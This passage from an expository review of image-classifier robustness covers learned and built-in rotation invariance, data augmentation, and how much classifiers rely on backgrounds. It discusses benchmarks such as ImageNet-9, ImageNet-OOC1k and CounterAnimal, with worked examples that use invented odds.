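*Zoom In* calls this pattern "unioning over cases". The detectors are sensitive to where the parts are. A detector for a head with a neck, for instance, responds to the head only on the correct side. The pattern somewhat surprised the researchers, because the network could have reached a similar tolerance more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Parts of the head also influence the final neurons through more direct connections, so the two pathways are not the whole explanation.

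Keeping track of where parts are can also limit tolerance. A car detector in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and car windows at the top. An overturned car has these positions reversed, so the detector should respond to it weakly. This is an inference from the weights, as Olah and colleagues do not report testing the detector on an overturned car. It also concerns only one neuron, and the network might still recognise the car from other evidence, such as the wheels alone, which look much the same either way up. But joining two cases makes a network tolerant of only those two. Photographs often show dogs facing left or right but rarely show cars on their roofs, so training does little to encourage a pathway for upside-down cars.

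This account depends on people inspecting neurons and deciding which ones belong together. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have "holes" where a rotated or flipped copy is missing, and that a neuron may be wired slightly differently from others in its family. They also found curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

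### Building the symmetry into the network

Group-equivariant networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, provide the rotated copies by design. An ordinary convolutional network uses the same weight between two neurons whenever their relative position is the same. A group-equivariant network extends this rule to a larger set of transformations, such as rotations by 90 degrees. If T is one of them, the weight from neuron a to neuron b has to satisfy

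W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The network therefore learns one curve detector and gets the others by rotating its weights.

Olah and colleagues used this design to test their interpretation of InceptionV1. They trained a loosely similar network in which half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. It learned its own versions of InceptionV1's curve detectors and several other rotated families. This is good evidence that the families in InceptionV1 are real, although the researchers did not tune the new network and its accuracy was very poor.

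Building invariance into a network need not make it less accurate. *Quick ViTs* (2025) builds the eight symmetries of a square (quarter-turns, with and without a mirror flip) into vision transformers. A large transformer invariant to all eight matched an ordinary one while using 61% of the computation. A smaller invariant version also did better than its ordinary counterpart on most measures when classifying white blood cells, which have no natural upright orientation.

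The drawback is that designers must know in advance which transformations leave the label unchanged. A network that is strictly invariant to half-turns could not use orientation to tell a 6 from a 9. It would also treat an upright tree and its upside-down reflection in a lake as equally good evidence for "tree", which the designers may not want.

### How much comes from the data

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos tried to separate the contributions of the network's design, the training photographs and data augmentation. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), they compared a convolutional network, ResNet18, with a vision transformer, before and after training on ImageNet. They also trained the ResNet18 with and without augmentation. Their measure of invariance uses the list of numbers f(x) that the network computes just before its class scores:

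invariance = (b − d(f(x), f(g·x))) / b.

Here d is the cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction, and b is the distance between two randomly chosen images. The score is 1 if the transformation changed nothing, and 0 if the image and its transformed copy are as far apart in the network's representation as two randomly chosen images.

Training made both networks more tolerant of shifts, and the transformer ended up slightly more tolerant than the convolutional network. Augmentation increased this tolerance only a little. The untrained ResNet18 was equivariant to shifts, as its design requires, but not invariant to them. Training did not change the average invariance to zooming in, and augmentation barely raised it. Training reduced invariance to rotation.

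Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for an explanation in the photographs by checking, for each class, which transformations made one picture more similar to another of the same class. Training tended to increase invariance to the transformations that did this well. Rotation was among the best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which people photograph at any angle. For most classes, changes of colour and lighting worked better than geometric changes. On this account, training reduces tolerance of rotation because most ImageNet objects have a usual way up, so their orientation helps the network classify them. However, the evidence is a correlation across transformations, and the study covers only one network of each design.

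Its accuracy figures also show that a built-in symmetry may not be enough. The researchers trained ResNet18 with different kinds of augmentation and tested it on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Augmentation during training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Crops of random size, always from the centre | 67.8% |
| Crops of fixed size, from a random place | 67.9% |
| Shifts of up to 30% of the width and height | 69.1% |
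| Crops of random size from a random place | 70.1% |

Shifting the training pictures accounted for most of the gain, even though convolution is supposed to handle shifts already. This may be partly because the network's built-in symmetry to shifts is only approximate. Shifts also push parts of the picture out of the frame, so the network has to classify objects from incomplete views.

Gruver and colleagues examined far more networks, 410 in all, with a measure designed for very small transformations. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t. They rotate the image, apply the network and undo the rotation on the output. If the network is perfectly equivariant, the result does not depend on t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it does change at the start:

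Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t·x) ] at t = 0.

Class scores have no rotation to undo, so the derivative is how fast the scores change as the picture begins to turn. The researchers squared the derivative, averaged the result over images and divided by the number of outputs to get a single error for each network.

More accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears (which slant the picture). Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional designs were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers. Larger networks, more training data and better training methods reduced the error more than a blurring step designed to prevent aliasing. Networks can therefore learn a symmetry that is not built into their design. On handwritten digits rotated to every angle, a pretrained vision transformer had a test error of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for an early group-equivariant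 network and 0.68% for the best specialised design. The transformer also benefited from large-scale pretraining, so these results do not isolate the effect of design.

Gruver and colleagues found that better networks are more equivariant to rotation, and Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training reduces invariance to it. Both may be true, because Gruver and colleagues compared trained networks with one another, while Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and used transformations of increasing strength. A network's scores can stay steady when a picture tilts by one degree and still change completely at 90 degrees. Gruver and colleagues prove that a network is fully equivariant if the Lie derivative is zero for every possible image, including upside-down ones, but they measured it on ordinary photographs, most of which are presumably upright.

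They also found that learned equivariance weakens on unfamiliar data. The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers showed similar gaps.

### Objects at angles the network has not seen

A network can sometimes recognise an object at an angle missing from its training pictures of that object, because it has seen other objects at that angle. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested how far this goes in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks on computer-generated pictures to tell apart 50 individual objects from one category, such as 50 models of aeroplane. The training pictures showed some of the aeroplanes from every direction and the rest from only a narrow range of directions, and the researchers then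 tested the networks on the missing views. They repeated the experiment with cars and with asymmetrical objects made of blocks, and for the aeroplanes they used four different networks, including a vision transformer.

The networks scored well above chance on some missing views and at or below chance (2%) on the others. They could recognise objects turned slightly from a familiar view or rotated in the plane of the picture, like a printed photograph turned on a table. They generally failed when the object turned in depth and showed a different side, with a partial exception for views with a similar outline, such as an aeroplane from the front and from behind.

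Cooper and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that predicts accuracy from the geometry alone. For each missing view, one term measures how close it is to a familiar view:

A = 1 − φ/π,

where φ is the smallest angle, in radians, that separates it from any view in training. Another term measures how nearly a rotation in the picture plane would produce it:

E = |c · e|,

where c is the direction of the camera, e is the axis of the rotation from a familiar view, and the researchers take the largest value over all familiar views. E is 1 if the object turns around the line of sight and 0 if it turns around an axis at right angles to it. With further terms for similar outlines, the formula's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the measured accuracy in every condition.

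As the number of aeroplanes shown from all directions rose from 10 to 40, the networks did better on views of the other aeroplanes that were missing from training. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so the gain came from variety. The networks improved mainly on rotations in the picture plane. Some of the benefit carried over between categories, for example from aeroplanes to block objects.

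To find out why, the researchers compared each neuron's average response to an object at familiar angles, a, with its average response at missing angles, b. They gave the neuron the score 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), which is 1 if the responses are equal. Scores were higher for missing views that the networks could recognise. The scores for aeroplanes with missing views were also close to those for aeroplanes that the networks had seen from every angle. Cooper and colleagues conclude that neurons learn from the fully shown aeroplanes to detect a part, such as a wing, at many angles, and that this tolerance carries over to any other aeroplane with a similar part. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations, and the researchers did not alter the neurons to see whether recognition changed.

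If the same holds for photographs, a network that has seen spoons and knives at every angle on a table may recognise a fork at an angle that is new for forks. It would be much less likely to recognise a fork viewed from the end of its handle. Cooper and colleagues suspect that rotations in depth are harder because parts of the object hide other parts.

### Measurements on recent vision transformers

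Many current systems use a large vision transformer as an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the lists for images and their rotated copies in four models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; and Qwen2.5-VL, which handles both images and text. In all four, the lists grew less similar as the angle of rotation increased. Similarity fell fastest in DINOv2 and stayed relatively high in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL.

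The ranking is less informative than the overall decline because the study averaged over all the patches for Qwen2.5-VL but used the classification token for CLIP and DINOv2. An average over patches may be less sensitive to rearrangement. Similarity also doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier might still find the right label in a list that has changed considerably.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested whether DINOv2's features remain usable after an image is transformed. The researchers computed a list of features for each patch of the transformed image, then moved each list back to its patch's original position. A simple program used the features to mark which kind of object each part of the picture belonged to. The score measures the overlap between the marked areas and the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match. If the features were equivariant, the transformation would not change the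 score. It was 0.762 for the original images and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped around the edges, but fell to 0.476 after an upside-down flip and 0.456 after a quarter-turn.

A version of DINOv2 that encodes the patches' positions using the distances between them scored 0.499 and 0.445 on the same two tests, so the original position codes are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. A more likely cause is that the contents of each patch look different when they are upside down or on their side.

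Sensitivity to orientation can be useful in an encoder. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) points out that captions may mention an object's orientation or the viewpoint, so training on captions encourages a model to keep this information instead of becoming invariant to it. To describe a picture of an overturned car, for example, a model must recognize both the car and its orientation.

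### Why augmentation leaves the background in place

Engineers can make a network more tolerant of rotation by adding rotated copies of the training photographs. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, networks trained with random rotations in the picture plane were highly accurate on the views that such rotations could produce. But rotating the photographs does not reduce reliance on the background, because the background turns with the object.

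*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which proposes augmentation that changes the background separately, splits an image into two parts with a mask m. The mask is 1 for pixels of the object and 0 elsewhere, so the object is m ⊙ x and the background is (1 − m) ⊙ x, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a flip, rotation or rescaling g of the whole image,

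g·x = g·(m ⊙ x) + g·((1 − m) ⊙ x).

The same g acts on both parts, so a fork on a dining table becomes a rotated fork on a rotated dining table.

In the invented collection of forks and screwdrivers, 450 of the 500 photographs with a dining table show forks. If an engineer replaces every photograph with ten rotated copies, 4,500 of the 5,000 photographs with a table show forks. A photograph with a table still has a 90% chance of showing a fork, so a rule based on the table is as accurate as before. The rotated copies may even make the rule more robust, because the network can learn to recognise tables at any angle. This is a deduction from how the transformations work rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that the table remains recognisable.

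Random cropping can make matters worse. In the usual procedure, as Bouchacourt and colleagues describe it, the program takes a crop covering between 8% and 100% of the picture's area from a random place and scales it to a standard size. The label stays the same even if the object is no longer in the crop. A crop showing a napkin and the edge of a plate can therefore be labelled "fork". Training can reduce the loss on that crop only by raising the fork score in response to napkins and plates, or by raising it for every picture.

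How often a crop misses the object entirely depends on where the object is. Suppose the picture, the crops and the area the object occupies are all square. If the object covers a tenth of the picture, about 21% of crops miss it when it is in a corner, and fewer than 1% when it is in the centre. A centred object of average size for ImageNet would always be at least partly visible. Crops that miss the object are therefore probably a problem mainly for classes with small or off-centre objects, although many more crops will show only a small piece of the object and a lot of background.

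Some direct evidence comes from MoCo, a method that trains a network without labels by taking two random crops of the same picture and training the network to give them similar features. *CASTing Your Model* (2020) shows a pair in which one crop has lost the picture's main object, a stop sign, so the network is learning to match the sign with its surroundings. In one test picture, a network trained with MoCo changed its answer from "bird" to "fish" when the researchers replaced the sky with water. A network trained with CAST, the paper's own method, which makes both crops include part of the main object, still answered "bird". But this is a single example, and CAST also trains the network to attend to the main object, so the crops may not be the only reason for the difference.

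For classifiers trained with labels, the evidence is less direct. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that random cropping raised accuracy overall but lowered it for about 12% of ImageNet classes, by up to 22 percentage points. Crops that miss the object could explain some of these losses, but the researchers found no clear pattern among the affected classes.

Augmentation can weaken an incidental cue if it changes the cue itself. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) added a mark to pictures of cats and dogs, at a height that depended on the class. Random crops moved the mark up or down by a few pixels. When the heights for the two classes were close together, the crops made them overlap, so the mark's position became harder to learn from. Random shifts should similarly weaken the location shortcut in the images of stars and moons, and random recolouring should weaken the colour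 cue in Arjovsky and colleagues' digits. However, a cue such as a dining table is still recognisable after a shift, a flip or a rotation.

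## How much classifiers rely on the background

A classifier's reliance on the background can mean that it gets the right answer from the background alone, that it fails when the background is removed, or that it classifies an image by a misleading background instead of the object. Researchers test each of these with a different kind of image.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency** | Can the classifier name the object from the background alone? | Remove the object and keep the background |
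| **Necessity** | Does the classifier need the background? | Keep the object and make the background uninformative |
| **Conflict** | Does a background typical of another class override the object? | Put the object on that background |

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. A classifier chooses between "fork" and "screwdriver" by multiplying the odds from each piece of evidence, as in the dumbbell example. A dining table in the background gives odds of 9:1 for a fork, a workbench gives 1:9 and a plain grey backdrop gives 1:1. The table lists the final odds for "fork".

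| Evidence from the fork itself | Dining table, no fork | Fork on dining table | Fork on grey | Fork on workbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tines in clear view, 99:1 | 9:1 | 891:1 | 99:1 | 11:1 |
| Tines blurred, 4:1 | 9:1 | 36:1 | 4:1 | 4:9 |
| Tines hidden, 1:2 | 9:1 | 9:2 | 1:2 | 1:18 |

The dining table alone is sufficient for the classifier to predict "fork" in all three rows. It is necessary only when the tines are hidden, because that is the only case where the classifier gets the fork wrong on a grey background. The workbench makes the classifier get the fork wrong when the tines are blurred or hidden, but not when they are clearly visible. High accuracy on backgrounds without the object therefore does not show that a classifier will fail when the background changes.

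### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with photographs of cows. A commercial program recognised a cow on an alpine pasture, but missed one cow on a beach and labelled another only as a mammal. The paper measures the problem systematically using pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals. The background in each camera's pictures hardly changes, and heat or movement triggers the shutter, so no photographer chooses the scene.

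"Recognition in Terra Incognita" (Beery et al., 2018) uses a dataset of 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same locations and on images from nine new locations. It misclassified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference.

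When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on crops around the animals, the error fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11.5. But the ratio of the two errors, which they emphasise, rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4.

Some of the remaining gap may still come from the background, since a rectangular crop includes some vegetation. The cameras also differed in other ways, such as whether they used infrared light or a white flash. The experiment therefore measures how much worse classifiers do in a new place, and the background explains only part of that. *WildIng* (2026), which studies recognition across regions, still uses these pictures, alongside camera-trap photographs from the African savanna.

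### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated the background from the other differences by editing photographs. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per broad class, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

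The researchers made seven altered versions of the dataset. In three of them, they removed the object by blacking out the box around it, blacking out only its silhouette, or filling the box with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided programs that fill holes with realistic content, because such a program might have learned to put an insect on a flower. In the other four, they cut out the object with an automatic tool and placed it on black or on the background of another picture, which came from the same class, a random class or the next class on the list.

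The table gives the accuracy of three copies of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training pictures.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on about four times as many pictures | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
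| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Background only, with the object's box filled in | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs correctly. An earlier paper, *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, found a smaller effect with an older network. These results show that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. The 40.5% in the table is stronger evidence that they do, because it comes from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

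Some of this accuracy may come from the missing object's size, which the edits can reveal. A network trained on objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, but it still scored about 23% on background-only pictures.

Xiao and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it classified the original photograph correctly but failed when the object appeared on a random background. This figure probably overstates how often the model needs the background. A random background usually points to a wrong class, so the test also measures the effect of conflicting cues, and pasting makes the object harder to recognise. Accuracy fell by 32 points with random backgrounds, and by 12 points even when the new background came from the same class. It fell by 23 points on a black background, which doesn't point to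 any class as clearly.

Other researchers have made the background uninformative by adding random noise to it. Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, found that noise on the object usually did more harm than noise on the background, though the reverse was true in some pictures. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to regions containing a known spurious feature. On pictures of loggerhead turtles, noise on one background feature lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1% and CLIP's from 84.6% to 30.8%. These are illustrative cases, not averages, and noise may also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the loss of the background.

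The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class minus its accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of pasting. For the ResNet-50 trained on more pictures, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6, or 14.3 percentage points. The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across five network designs trained on the nine classes, and from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet.

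The researchers could not fully explain this difference. Training with 144 detailed classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, but adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it. Training against small adversarial pixel changes did not help.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class (the abstract of the ICLR version gives 88%, presumably the same figure rounded). The most misleading insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects. These are worst cases from a search through many backgrounds, so they are weak evidence of how often a network would fail on a typical background.

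### Training on random backgrounds

Training can almost eliminate the background gap. Xiao and colleagues trained the network in the last column of the ImageNet-9 table on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes, so the background no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy was between 71% and 75% on every test set that contained the object, and close to chance on backgrounds alone.

The network trained only on pasted objects scored 73.2% on the original photographs, nearly 13 points less than the network trained on those photographs. Part of this loss is probably due to ignoring useful information in the background. Natural photographs were also unfamiliar to the network, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. On pasted objects with backgrounds from the same class, where the network trained on the original photographs could still use the background, the difference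 was only 2.5 points.

### Why better networks score higher on both tests

Xiao and colleagues compared ImageNet-trained networks of different accuracy. The more accurate networks tended to score higher on backgrounds alone but also to have smaller background gaps. These results are compatible if the two tests measure different kinds of reliance on the background.

Suppose that seeing a fork gives a weak classifier odds of 4:1 that the object is a fork, and seeing a dining table in the background gives it odds of 3:1. For a strong classifier, the odds are 100:1 and 9:1. For each classifier, a workbench in the background lowers the odds of a fork by the same factor that a dining table raises them.

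| Probability of "fork" | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table, no fork | 75% | 90% |
| Fork on dining table | 92% | 99.9% |
| Fork on workbench | 57% | 92% |
| Difference between the two backgrounds | 35 points | 8 points |

A strong classifier extracts more information from the background than a weak one does, and even more from the object. It is therefore more accurate on images that show only a background, and it loses less accuracy when the background is misleading.

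MobileNet, the least accurate of the five ImageNet networks in the main comparison, scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate network scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. But the trend is not perfectly regular, since ResNet-50, in the middle for accuracy, had the smallest gap, at 6.0 points. The paper's summary, that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, fits the overall trend in the gap but not the scores on backgrounds alone.

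### ImageNet-OOC1k and graded mismatch

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object or doesn't. *How Far Is Too Far?* introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, which measures the mismatch on a continuous scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet validation photographs, used a program to fill the holes and checked each result by eye. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. They combined these objects with 260 of the backgrounds to make about 954,000 pictures, and tested 35 models on them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP.

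The scale uses the last layer of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. This layer has a list of weights u_i for each class i, and the class score depends on how well the picture's features match that list. The distance between classes i and j is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged the distances from ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there. If that was a hen, other birds come early in the ranking.

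Average accuracy fell steadily in every model as the distance grew. It was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 farthest ranks than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. The odds of a correct answer fell by nearly 4% for every 100 ranks.

ImageNet-OOC1k can also be used to test whether the background is sufficient or necessary for recognizing an object. Six representative models identified the missing object from the background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. When a model's first answer was wrong, it was one of the 25 classes closest to the missing object about a quarter of the time, roughly nine times the chance rate. When objects were placed on black, white or random-noise backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore relied mostly on the object, but the background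 also helped.

The 13.3% is surprisingly high compared with ImageNet-9, where networks trained on ImageNet scored only 12% to 21% on backgrounds alone, even though there were just nine classes. One possible reason is that the copied strips in ImageNet-9 leave an unnatural-looking box in the picture, whereas the program used for ImageNet-OOC1k filled the holes more realistically. That program might also have left hints about the missing object, although the researchers rejected backgrounds with visible remains.

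### Nature scenes and human-related scenes

The steady decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. Bersch and co-authors computed the correlation between distance and accuracy for each background. It was negative for 184, and strongly so (−0.5 or below) for 129. For the other 76, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less similar to the one originally there.

Most of the backgrounds with a strongly negative correlation were nature scenes, such as sea, forest or snow. Human-related scenes, such as roads, tables and rooms, more often had weak or positive correlations. The researchers hypothesize that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, whereas many different things can plausibly lie on a table. Every background received objects from the same 918 classes, but nobody measured how plausible each combination was.

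### Checks on pasting and circularity

Differences in how large the objects were or how crudely they were cut out explain little of the fall in accuracy. The researchers chose each object's size and position without regard to distance, then checked 18 properties of the composites, including area, position and the complexity of the outline. None had a correlation with distance larger than 0.027. The area of the box around the object could explain more of the decline than any other property, but it accounted for only about 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

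They also fitted a regression for each model to control for other differences. Controlling for placement, size and the difficulty of each background left the decline almost unchanged. Controlling for the difficulty of each cut-out as well reduced it by about a third, to 9.9 points, so some of the raw decline arose because harder cut-outs tended to appear at greater distances. They also measured how abruptly brightness and colour changed at the object's edge in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adding these measurements barely altered the result.

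The result could also be circular, because the researchers used classifiers to define the distances and then used the distances to predict classifiers' errors. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in the eight tested models that had contributed to the scale, but it also fell by 13.3 points in 21 models from families that had not. With new scales built from three networks that had learned without labels, accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points, although the researchers used ImageNet labels to train the last layer, from which they took the distances.

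The decline reversed at large distances with some other measures of similarity. Accuracy fell and then rose again when the researchers ranked classes using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, or the direct visual similarity of example pictures. When they used CLIP's representation of class names, accuracy also recovered for most models, but not for CLIP itself.

The finding is therefore narrower than the phrase "semantic distance" suggests. Accuracy declines with distance as classifiers separate classes, not with distance in meaning generally. A simplified calculation suggests why. If a picture's final features are roughly the sum of a part from the object, h_o, and a part from the background, h_b, the score of the object's class is

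u_o · (h_o + h_b) = u_o · h_o + u_o · h_b.

Unlike a background from a distant class, one that usually accompanies a similar class tends to match u_o fairly well and so raise the correct class's score. If this account is right, any classifier whose final features include background information should show some decline, so the size of the decline is more informative than its existence.

### Objects found in the patches but lost in the prediction

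To look for signs of the object inside a vision transformer, the researchers used its last layer to classify each of the 196 patches separately, and did this for 75,000 composites. When the network's final answer was correct, the layer had usually classified many patches as the object. In some composites, which the paper calls "found-but-lost", it classified many patches as the object but the final answer was still wrong.

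When the network misclassified an image even though its patches had registered the object, the correct class was among its top five answers 98.7% of the time, and typically ranked second. When few patches had registered the object, the correct class was in the top five only 37% of the time. In the first group, the evidence for the object in the patches kept growing in the last layer, while the classification token, from which the network computes its answer, moved away from the correct class.

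To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, the researchers wrote a rule that replaced the top answer with the runner-up when the two scores were close, the runner-up's patches formed a compact cluster, and the two classes were not too similar. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. Together with some other corrections, it raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures, so the gain on new pictures might be smaller. The rule also improved accuracy in four other transformers, including one without a classification token.

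These cases do not explain most of the effect of distance. As the mismatch grew, the extra errors came mainly from pictures in which few patches registered the object at all. A patch's output is also hard to interpret, because self-attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established what causes the errors.

### CLIP and the dispute over CounterAnimal

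To classify a picture, CLIP turns the picture and a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a fork", into lists of numbers and picks the class whose list is most similar to the picture's. CLIP's captioned training pictures are much more varied than ImageNet's, so it might depend less on ImageNet's typical backgrounds.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier comparisons favoured CLIP because the pictures chosen for them exposed the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. They collected CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs in which the common group shows animals against their usual backgrounds and the counter group shows the same kinds of animal against plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models of various designs did notably worse on the counter group. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

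An earlier version, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, called ImageNet models more robust than CLIP. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues say more cautiously that the spurious features in CounterAnimal have limited influence on ImageNet models. The caution is sensible because their own objection also applies to CounterAnimal. Choosing backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy will tend to make other models look better by comparison.

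In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that the gap between the groups measures reliance on backgrounds at all. They divided each picture into regions of similar patches, hid one region at a time from CLIP and recorded how much this lowered the picture's match with the class CLIP had chosen. They counted a wrong answer as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background.

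CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the pictures in the common group and 46.6% of those in the counter group. The background caused a similar share of the errors in each group, 6.2% and 7.3%. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all common pictures and 3.4% of all counter pictures, a difference that accounts for only a tenth of the gap in error rates. CLIP mostly confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the groups also differ in the animals' poses and the camera's viewpoint.

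*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports part of this criticism with a different method, which isolates the object with a mask before classifying it. Masking hardly changed the gap between the groups for some CLIP models (it stayed at about 10 points in one and 6 in another), so the background cannot be the only cause, at least for those models.

However, counting background-driven errors from such regions probably misses some. Jaguars and cheetahs look alike, so when CLIP labels a jaguar "cheetah", nearly all its evidence for that label may come from the animal, even if a little dry grass caused the error. The method would attribute that error to the animal because it measures support for the chosen class, not why that class scored higher than the correct one.

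The paper's new dataset, COVAR, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, and by more than 50 points for some classes. Yet only 15.6% of the errors, or 7.5% of the pictures, counted as background-driven. The published figures do not show whether the editing damaged many of the objects or the new backgrounds caused errors that the method did not attribute to them.

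Across 18 CLIP-type models, between 14% and 36% of the errors on these pictures were due to the background. Of two models trained on the DataComp dataset, the one with smaller patches had a lower share of such errors (14.2%, against 23.6% with large patches). OpenAI's corresponding pair showed the reverse (15.6% with small patches and 14.0% with large ones), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The share of errors due to the background rose sharply when the objects were smaller.

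CLIP relies on backgrounds less than ordinary classifiers in some tests but not in others. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well models could tell pictures of a class from distractors that contained the class's spurious features but not the class itself. CLIP did better than linear classifiers on this test of sufficiency, and larger versions of CLIP did better still. CLIP also had relatively low background-only accuracy on ImageNet-OOC1k. In tests of conflict, CLIP showed the same decline with distance as other models on ImageNet-OOC1k and did comparatively badly on CounterAnimal.

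There is less evidence about multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. ImageNet-OOC1k tested 35 models and COVAR tested 18, but none were of this kind. DASH studied a related failure, in which these models report an object that is absent. This is evidence about whether the background is sufficient to produce an answer, not about what the models do when the object and background conflict. Many of these models use an encoder similar to CLIP's, so they may inherit some of its weaknesses. But the language model processes the encoder's output further and could correct an error or add to it, so results for CLIP don't necessarily apply to them.

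### What composite images cannot show

Composites let researchers change the background while keeping the object the same, which is hard to do with natural photographs. But the pasted object may have a rough edge, the wrong lighting or no shadow. Quality can vary a great deal even within one collection. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek, 2025) sorts 434,121 pictures, most of them with new backgrounds, into five grades from "bad" to "very good". Comparing composites with other composites removes the average effect of such flaws, but not the effect of flaws that depend on the particular combination of object and background, such as a brightly lit dog in a dark room.

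Cutting an object out of an image also removes its physical relations to the scene. A dumbbell in someone's hand is partly hidden by fingers, and the arm shows how big the dumbbell is and how a person uses it. If a classifier fails on the cut-out, the cause could be the missing arm, the missing gym or the gap where the fingers were. Identifying the cause would require changing each of these separately.

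Composite images, which pair objects with random backgrounds, do not show how often a classifier will fail in use, because many of these combinations almost never occur in practice. A classifier with a 14-point background gap could lose a lot of accuracy for a shop that photographs all its stock on one workbench, but almost none if the shop's pictures resemble the training data. To estimate the actual loss, the shop would need to test the classifier on labelled photographs of its own stock. Those photographs would also differ from the training data in other ways, so this test alone could not show how much of the loss came from the background.

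## Turned, small and off-centre objects

An object gives a classifier less evidence when it appears at an unfamiliar angle or fills only a small part of the picture. In the fork example, blurring the tines was enough to make the classifier base its answer on the workbench, and it might do the same when the fork is upside down or far from the camera. Experiments on object size support this prediction, but most experiments on orientation show only that recognition fails, because the researchers left the background out or did not vary it separately.

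### Early tests of unusual poses

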